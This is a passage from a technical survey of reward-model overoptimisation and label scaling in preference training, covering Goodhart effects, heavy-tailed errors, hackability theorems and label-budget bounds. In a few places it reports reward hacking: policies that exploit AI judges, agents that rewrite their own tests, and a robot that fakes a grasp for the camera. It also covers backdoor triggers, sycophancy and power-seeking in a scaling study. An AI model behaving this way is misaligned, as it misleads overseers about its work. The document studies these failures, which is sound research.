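There is some direct evidence from people about the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more and more weight to the texts that a proxy scored highly, and followed the average human rating. They proved that, for small KL divergences, the gain is approximately

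A√KL + B × KL

This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. Coefficients estimated from 30% of the texts predicted the gain on the other 70%, and were better predictors than A alone. However, the team checked the formula only up to a divergence of 0.10 nats, while best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. The human ratings therefore support the square-root rise, but the range is too small to test the decline. In a small trial of real DPO training, scored by a reward model, the policy gained only about half as much as the ideal reweighting would have at the same divergence.

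Human judgements in the Stiennon and Dubois studies show the same rise and fall in quality. The fitted coefficients probably do not carry over to people, because they depend on the reward model, the labels and the training method. They also leave out labellers' mistakes, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. A developer who wants to find the peak for a new policy still has to pay people to judge its answers as training proceeds.

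## Why the true reward stops rising and then falls

Answers optimised against a reward model improve by less than its scores suggest, and after enough optimisation they get worse. Ordinary random error in the scores explains why they improve less, but not why they get worse. Quality falls only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse, on average, than answers that score slightly lower.

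Gao and colleagues interpret their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target.

| Goodhart effect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | The winning answer is one that the reward model happened to overrate |
| Extremal | A pattern in the training data breaks down for unusual answers | Longer answers were better in the training data, but extremely long ones are not |
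| Causal | A feature accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the reward model | The policy recognises a weakness in an AI judge and writes answers to exploit it |

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to produce adversarial effects, and warned that more capable models might not follow the fitted curves. The 2026 survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues already lists policies that exploit an AI judge's biases and agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them.

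### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose that an answer's proxy reward is its true reward, X, plus an error, Z. The two are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero. Picking the answer with the highest score then favours good answers, but also answers with lucky errors. Measured from the average answer, the expected result is

true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

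where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, only a quarter is.

When X and Z both have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 sampling raises the average proxy reward by 1.46 and the true reward by 0.73. Best-of-100 raises them by 3.55 and 1.77, and best-of-1,000 by 4.58 and 2.29. The gap widens, but the true reward never falls, because its gain is always half the proxy gain.

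Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell, so they concluded that their reward models' errors must break these assumptions or that another Goodhart effect was involved. They link the regressional effect to α in their fitted curves, which measures how much early optimisation helps. They attribute most of β, the coefficient that produces the decline, to extremal effects.

Causal effects, much like noise, waste some of the optimisation. For example, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers, which adds no information. Padding lowers quality only once the extra length starts to annoy or mislead the reader.

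### When a feature stops going with quality

Wang and colleagues point out that surface features can come to dominate the scores as optimisation moves the policy away from the kinds of answers that people labelled. Length is the best-known of these features. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

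Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. This may have been a reasonable lesson from the training data, where an apology could mark a polite refusal or a corrected mistake. The policy learned to apologise to get higher scores, and kept doing so until training collapsed. Huang and colleagues illustrate this one case and do not report how often such collapses happen.

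They also compared the policy's internal activations for answers they had sorted by hand into normal and overoptimised. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.75 between two normal answers, 0.67 between two overoptimised ones and 0.45 between one of each. The overoptimised answers were therefore a recognisably different kind of text, rather than normal answers with unlucky scores.

A small example shows how such a feature can first help and then harm. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) imagines a policy with three possible answers to a prompt. Each has a true chance of being acceptable and a score for some spurious feature, such as a confident tone. The reward model weights acceptability at 0.6 and the spurious feature at 0.4.

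| Answer | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst but has the highest proxy reward. Gans gives the true acceptability at the start and as the KL penalty approaches zero. The values in between come from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β.

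| Penalty weight β | KL divergence | Probability of the third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 nats | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 nats | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 nats | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 nats | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 nats | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 nats | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

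Light optimisation mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is a real improvement. By β = 0.02 the second answer has almost disappeared, and the proxy reward can rise further only if the third answer replaces the first. Each such replacement raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers the true acceptability by 0.5.

Across the reference policy's answers, this reward model's scores correlate strongly with true acceptability (0.88). *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy is correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. By that definition, Gans's policy is reward hacking in the last two rows but not at β = 0.01, because quality there, though down from its peak, is still above its starting level.

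### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

The reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from Gans's reference policy. All its mistakes involve the third answer, which is rare in a test but common after optimisation. Accuracy among the highest-scoring answers therefore matters much more than average accuracy.

Two hypothetical reward models make the difference clearer. The first ranks all answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst 1% at the top, so it is right on 98% of random pairs. The second ranks the better half of answers perfectly and above the worse half, but orders the worse half at random, so it is right on 87.5%.

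With best-of-10 sampling, both models work well. On average, the first picks answers at the 82nd percentile of true quality and the second at the 91st. With best-of-100, the first falls to the 37th percentile, because at least one of the worst answers is usually among the hundred. With best-of-1,000, it picks one of the worst answers almost every time, while the second picks answers at the 99.9th percentile. The first model still scores higher on the test because the test gives every pair equal weight, while heavy optimisation depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking. This may be one reason why test accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

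### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme errors are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

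For a heavy-tailed example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A new policy has a 10/t chance of giving an answer with an error above t, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. These answers alone add at least 10 to the average proxy reward.

| Error above | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats |
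| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats |

The proxy gain stays large while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The true reward barely changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before and the rest are selected for their errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the proxy gain does not stay large as the KL divergence shrinks. A one-in-a-billion error is then only about six standard deviations above average, so giving such an answer 1% of the time adds only 0.06 standard deviations to the proxy reward.

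Kwa and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true reward itself has a light tail. It proves that there are policies with a huge proxy reward and no gain in true reward, but it does not prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase the divergence along with the reward. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit.

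To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

The team also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually high. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These two reward models therefore seem to have light tails, although samples of this size cannot reveal one-in-a-billion errors and no search can cover every possible string.

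If the tails are light, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the declines happen because errors depend on quality, so the features that inflate a score also make the answer worse. They acknowledge that better searches might instead find heavy tails in open models, or that OpenAI's models might have had them.

True quality can fall as the proxy reward rises if the size of the reward model's errors depends on quality, even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average have a variance of 4. Answers that score above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74. The average falls to 0.57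 for scores above 2 and to 0.32 for scores above 4, because a growing share of the top-scoring answers are mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as 0, but the average turns back up and approaches 1 at extreme scores. With either limit, the true gain stays bounded however high the proxy reward goes.

### Whether any imperfect proxy is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when optimising a proxy reward could never lower the true reward. It calls the two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

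"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans a given room or never does, because choosing rooms that earn more proxy reward then never lowers the true reward.

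This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it goes from always cleaning only the kitchen to choosing the kitchen or the attic with equal probability and cleaning only that room. Its average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.5, while its average true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot or model can choose any mixture of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable (raising it never lowers the true reward) only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. Each reward therefore rises fastest in one direction of change. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

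The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a set of policies that includes at least one policy together with all small variations on it. For a finite list of policies, useful safe proxies exist if the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original statement. A language model assigns adjustable probabilities to its answers, so the relevant result is the negative one, that every useful but imperfect reward model is hackable.

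That conclusion means only that a harmful change exists. Optimisation may never make that change, or may make it only after a long period of improvement. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy may still be safe under limited optimisation.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the harm tends to come late. It also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and it represents all possible policies as points in a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward each increase in a particular direction through this solid. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. When the policy reaches a face, it can go no further that way, so it turns and moves along the face in whatever direction still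 raises the proxy reward. That new direction may lower the true reward, and so may each later turn.

In Gans's example the solid is a triangle, with one answer at each corner. Optimisation first moves the policy towards the corner for the first answer. As the second answer's probability falls to zero, the policy reaches the edge between the first and third answers, then follows it towards the third.

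Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small simulated tasks, such as moving around a grid. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and did so less often when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. The percentage depends on how they chose the tasks and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often the true reward will decline in language models.

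The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, a developer can avoid any decline in the true reward by stopping optimisation when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the task. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, which is hard to get when nobody can measure the true reward directly.

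### What more labels can fix

More labels reduce the random error from fitting a reward model to a limited sample. If the error variance equals the variance of true quality, then by the variance formula half of the gain in the reward model's score is real. Halving the error variance raises that share to two-thirds. More labels cannot remove errors about things the reward model cannot check, such as whether a cited document exists.

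Extra labels on the reference policy's answers help less with unfamiliar answers, because they mostly cover familiar ones. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 answers. A kind of answer that makes up 2% of the policy's output, like Gans's third answer, would appear about 400 times, which is probably enough to correct its score. A one-in-a-million kind would most likely not appear at all, yet best-of-1,000 sampling on 1,000 prompts draws a million answers and would produce one of that kind on average.

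Labels on the optimised policy's own answers are more useful here, because the labellers see what the policy has started to do. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on such labels at intervals would reduce the part of the loss that β describes but leave the regressional part unchanged. The calculation assumes the coefficients stay the same from one round to the next. Heavy-tailed errors are harder to correct with labels because the extreme cases are so rare, but a developer can remove the tail without labels by capping the reward.

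No number of labels will make a reward model rank every policy perfectly, so it will remain hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But Karwowski and colleagues' results suggest that the true reward is less likely to fall if more labels reduce the angle between it and the proxy.

Collecting more labels does not correct mistakes that most labellers share. In an early OpenAI experiment, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People labelling more videos from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake.

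## How much improvement a given number of labels can support

The improvement that preference labels can support grows very slowly with the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for this limit in a simplified setting and tested the formula's shape with simulated labels. Under their formula, going from 10,000 labels to a million raises the limit by about a fifth.

### The simplified setting

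Suppose there is a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to any given prompt with probability p. If p = 1, every answer is relevant to every prompt, so every label is useful everywhere, but if p is small, labels on answers to one prompt rarely help with another.

The developer picks M pairs of answers without knowing anything about their rewards, and a labeller marks the better answer in each pair. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards either, so its answers earn μ on average. The new policy may use the labels in any way, as long as its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Aouad and colleagues proved that its average gain over the reference policy then obeys

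gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where min{ } means the smaller of the two quantities. For example, with 10,000 labels and p = 1, log(1 + 2pM) is 9.9. With a divergence budget of 2 nats, the divergence is the limiting factor, and the gain is at most 2σ. With a budget of 50 nats, the labels are the limiting factor, and the gain is at most 4.45σ.

### Why the gain has a ceiling

The proof derives one limit from the divergence and another from the labels. The limit from the divergence takes four steps.

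1. The reference policy picks its answer without knowing the rewards, so the answer's reward, R, behaves like a random draw from the normal distribution. For any positive number t, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is then at most exp(t²σ²/2).
2. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the reference policy.
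3. Applied to the quantity t(R − μ), this gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The result holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from the labels ignores the divergence.

1. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ.
2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best relevant answer in the dataset beats μ. Z is zero if no relevant answer does.
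3. The dataset contains at most 2pM relevant answers on average. Adding up their exponentials shows that the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).
4. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms therefore gives average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

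The logarithm appears because very good answers are rare under a normal distribution. The chance that an answer beats the average by x standard deviations shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2), so the number of answers people must examine to find one that good grows roughly as exp(x²/2).

The proof holds even if labellers give the exact reward of every answer they see, so better labels cannot raise this ceiling, although they can bring a developer closer to it. The ceiling also does not depend on how the developer trains the reward model.

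Aouad and colleagues also show how to get fairly close to the ceiling. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and has people compare every pair, so a million labels cover about 1,414 answers. Error-free labels rank all of these answers, so the policy can pick the best relevant one. With p = 1 and enough divergence, the gain approaches about 71% of the ceiling as M grows. Random labelling errors do not change this result, because with enough comparisons per answer, ranking the answers by how often they win leads to nearly the same choice.

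The theorem does not explain why true quality eventually falls. In this setting, an ideal reward model would score each answer by its expected reward given the labels, and optimising against those scores could never lower the average true reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from imperfect reward models. The theorem also does not cover adaptive labelling, in which earlier labels determine which pairs people see next.

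### The test with simulated labels

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 comparisons (two prompts) and all 300,000. They then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward that the chosen answers reached at any number of samples.

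They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks, trying four functions for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for. In the noisy rows, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always favouring the better answer. In the last row, they reweighted the sampled answers by exp(reward/β), an idealised form of reinforcement learning, instead of picking the best one.

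| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. √log M and log M fit almost equally well, with log M slightly better in the second row. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but showed no reliable difference for the smallest.

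Whether improvement grows with √log M or log M, where M is the number of labels, matters little for a developer's next purchase. If each curve is fitted to the measured rise between 600 and 300,000 labels, going to 30 million labels would add another 59% of that rise under √log M and 74% under log M. Under √M, it would add more than nine times the original rise.

A power law with a small exponent is harder to exclude, and the team did not try one. Over the range they tested, M^0.1 differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 8% of its total rise. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish quickly, but it doesn't establish whether they follow a logarithm or a small power of M.

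The theorem also matches the experiment only loosely. The proxies chose among new answers to prompts that were not in the training comparisons. Taken literally, the theorem allows no gain on such answers. Real reward models do better because they generalise. For instance, they can learn from a few examples that made-up citations are bad, and give lower scores to other answers that contain them. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this ability.

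The proxies also supported much less improvement per label than the theorem's best case allows. Best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL divergence of about 8 nats, which about 1,500 labels could support if p were 1. More labels would then not have raised the ceiling on improvement, but the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 labels.

Other features of the experiment limit what a developer can conclude from it. The labels came from a reward model, so they had none of the errors that most people share. But random errors in the noisy runs were probably more frequent than those of paid labellers. They reversed 33.6% of the labels, so two such labellers would agree at most 66% of the time, compared with 72% or more for the Ouyang and Stiennon teams' labellers. The number of prompts also rose in step with the number of comparisons, so 300,000 comparisons spread over more prompts might have worked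 better. The team did not train a policy on any of the reward models.

### What a hundred times more labels buys

The next table applies the formula with p = 1 and enough divergence for the labels to be the limiting factor. The price of $10 per label is realistic for an expert who compares short answers.

| Labels | Divergence they can support | Ceiling on the gain | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
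| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.94σ | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.39σ | $10 million |
| 10,000,000 | 16.8 nats | 5.80σ | $100 million |
| 100,000,000 | 19.1 nats | 6.18σ | $1 billion |

Going from 10,000 labels to a million costs another $9.9 million and raises the ceiling by 21%. The next hundredfold increase costs another $990 million and raises it by 15%. At a million labels, one more label raises the ceiling by less than a hundredth of what it would at 10,000. A developer would need about 1.4 million labels to raise the ceiling from 4.45σ to 5.45σ, and about 540 million to raise it to 6.45σ.

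Collecting a hundred times as many labels supports about 4.6 more nats of optimisation, whatever the starting point. In best-of-n sampling, this corresponds to drawing a hundred times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence budget in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget misses some of the available improvement and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer can use the rule to decide how much to increase the budget after buying more labels, but not to set the initial budget.

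Adding labels raises the ceiling more when each label generalises poorly. If p is one in a thousand, going from 10,000 labels to a million raises the ceiling from 2.47σ to 3.90σ, or 58%. The 21% is therefore a low estimate for a developer whose labels each help with only a few prompts. Further increases still bring diminishing gains in this case.

Under a power law, each doubling of the data improves the result by the same percentage. With the exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for pretraining data, a doubling lowers the loss by about 6%. Under the formula for labels, by contrast, a doubling raises the ceiling by 3.4% at 10,000 labels, 2.4% at a million and 1.8% at 100 million.

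Loss and reward are different quantities, so these percentages are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare ceilings. If the ceiling itself grew as M^0.095, it would rise from 4.45σ at 10,000 labels to 6.9σ at a million, instead of 5.39σ, and to 10.7σ at 100 million, instead of 6.18σ.

A reward model's loss can still follow a power law. Wang and colleagues found this on tests of spotting flawed answers, using reward models trained on forum votes. A reward model can keep getting better at predicting which answer people prefer in an average pair, even while answers much better than the current best remain extremely rare.

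### How many bits a safe objective needs

Aouad and colleagues put an upper limit on how much good a policy can do with a given number of labels. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider harm instead, and work out how much information about the designer's wishes a fixed objective must contain for a very capable AI agent to pursue it safely. They conclude that the amount is impractically large if the objective judges only outcomes, and not the actions that lead to them.

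In this setting, the designer has a true reward, from −1 to 1, for every possible outcome. The agent receives a proxy reward, learns how the world works, and then chooses the policy that maximises the average proxy reward. Two baselines define how bad the result can be.

- **A policy chosen in ignorance.** A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. It does nothing useful, but little harm.
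- **A capable agent with an arbitrary goal.** An agent that skilfully maximises a random reward function may rearrange the world into something its designer would find worthless.

Marklund and colleagues assume that the arbitrary goal gives a much worse result than ignorance, with an average true reward near zero. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. Their theorem is that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

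D / a bits

of information about the true reward. Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes-or-no variables. The first has a probability of "yes" equal to the safety threshold. The second has a probability equal to the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation.

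D is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, scaled by the threshold. Dividing by a accounts for the possibility that the agent can't reach that outcome, in which case the designer must supply a list of alternatives. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the second probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits if a is one in a million, and at least 4 billion if a is one in a billion. A preference label is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit. If labels are the only source of information, the designer needs at least 4 million of them in the first case and 4 billion in the second. At $10 each, that many labels would cost $40 million and $40 billion respectively.

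Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An outcome there is a whole future record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. Specifying one terabyte would require 8 trillion comparisons. But a terabyte is the size of a complete description of one outcome, and D is much smaller unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, 40 bits are enough to pick out a safe one.

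The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution.
- The true reward is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world.
- The agent maximises the proxy fully, without any penalty for moving away from a safe starting policy.

The main objection is to the first assumption, that rewards are independent, because it makes generalisation impossible. Learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into groups, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards across groups. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now measures the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a particular group.

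They argue that grouping may not help much. If the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the number of bits stays the same. That condition seems unlikely to hold for broad groups. An agent running a grid can probably find some way to keep the power on in almost any circumstances, even if it cannot produce one exact sequence of log entries. If it could reach a given group half the time, the bound in the earlier example would fall from millions of bits to about 8.

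The second assumption is also doubtful, because people often prefer outcomes that resemble the present, and many of these are easy to bring about. The bound also counts information from every source, and comparisons need not supply all of it, because a pretrained language model has already learned much about what people value from ordinary text. The theorem shows that labels could run out if safety depended on listing good outcomes one by one, but not that they will run out for reward models that generalise.

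More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues also prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy reward within that limit can improve on the ignorant policy, provided the agent optimises it only lightly. The proof uses a KL penalty like the one in preference training, and requires only that some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. They see regular updates to the proxy as another possible solution, since the designer would not have to anticipate every outcome.

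### Using the same labels on more prompts

Reinforcement learning needs no new labels, so a developer with a fixed set of them can still train the policy on more prompts or draw more answers to each one. Hou and colleagues tested both. Performance soon levelled off, even with more than 200,000 prompts. The table gives average scores on five tests of reasoning and knowledge after PPO training of a 9-billion-parameter policy, which scored 50.7 before training.

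| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Drawing four times as many answers added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced better policies than the larger one. Drawing 16 answers per prompt made performance on that test worse. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in its preference data.

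More data for the reward model itself did help. The team trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions and used them to pick the best of several new solutions. For a given number of training solutions, covering more questions worked better than collecting more solutions to each. The labels were judgements of correctness rather than human preferences, but the result suggests that a developer with a fixed label budget should spread it over many prompts.

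In some experiments, more prompts made the policy worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million prompts to an original set of 1 million. The larger set brought no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

To find out why, the team looked at the reward model's scores for the policy's answers to the new prompts. The model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the policy's answer as better. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many with high scores were worse than the references and had scored well because of flaws in the reward model. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

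They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, combined them with the original million, and trained on mathematics and programming first. Human evaluators gave the resulting large policy an average score of 67.6, compared with 64.4 for one trained on the original prompts alone. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% lowered performance again.

This last result does not show that using more prompts is harmful in itself. The team had selected the prompts with the lowest scores, so a larger share necessarily included higher-scoring prompts, on which the reward model was easier to exploit. A better reward model might have made those prompts useful.

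More prompts can also help, at least on a much smaller scale. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a policy trained with reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts averaged 40.2 across a set of tests. It averaged 41.5 with 4,000 prompts and 42.1 with 8,000, so the second doubling brought about half the gain of the first. Extra prompts therefore seem useful while the policy can still learn from the reward model, but they cannot replace the labels needed to correct the reward model's mistakes.

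### Whether larger models need more labels

The formula of Aouad and colleagues has no term for policy size, so it gives no reason to buy more labels for a larger policy. Results from other kinds of training suggest that larger models might need fewer labels. In pretraining, larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics, larger models reached a lower test loss with the same amount of data. Its models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the advantage grew much more slowly beyond 32 billion.

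The effect of policy size is less consistent in preference training. Hou and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The larger policy may have had less room to improve on these tests, or the reward model may have been too weak to improve it much. In the second case, a larger policy needs a better reward model, and possibly more labels to train it. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the peak came at almost the same divergence for both policy sizes they tried.

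Stronger models may also need more labels before they show much benefit. *VaPR* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 preference examples. The weaker LLaVA models gained a lot from the first 3,000 examples and less from further ones. The stronger Qwen models gained less at first but more as the dataset grew. The two groups of models differed in more than size, so this is only indirect evidence about scale.

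How much improvement a given number of labels can support may depend on what the labels are meant to correct. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how many training examples were needed to bring several kinds of bad behaviour below fixed targets. He registered the method and the decision rule in advance. He tested seven versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, except for the last behaviour in the table, for which he used five versions with up to 14 billion.

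Canale fitted the number of examples needed as a power of model size, N, and counted compute as examples multiplied by N, so the exponent for compute is one higher than the exponent for examples. By his rule, scaling helps if the compute needed clearly grows more slowly than N, which means that larger models need fewer examples.

| Behaviour to correct | Exponent for computing | Exponent for examples | Examples needed by a model ten times larger | Verdict |
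|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | −1.05 | 91% fewer | Scaling helps |
| Stating risky goals, such as seeking power | 0.48 | −0.52 | 70% fewer | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.89 | −0.11 | 22% fewer | Undetermined |
| A planted response to a known trigger phrase | 1.01 | 0.01 | About the same | Undetermined |

Training on 4,096 examples without the trigger phrase failed to remove the planted response at four of the five sizes. More examples evidently help little if they do not cover the behaviour that needs correcting.

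The sycophancy result is the most relevant to preference labels, because labellers tend to favour agreement. Before correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, but larger models did not generally need more examples to correct this. One run with the 72-billion-parameter model needed many more, but Canale then ran two others, which needed only 128 to 256 examples each. The exponent for compute fell to 0.83, and the verdict remained undetermined.

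The encouraging result for false answers is less secure than it looks. The largest model started with a false-answer rate of 12%, already close to the 10% target, while the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead measured how many examples it took to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent for computing rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined.

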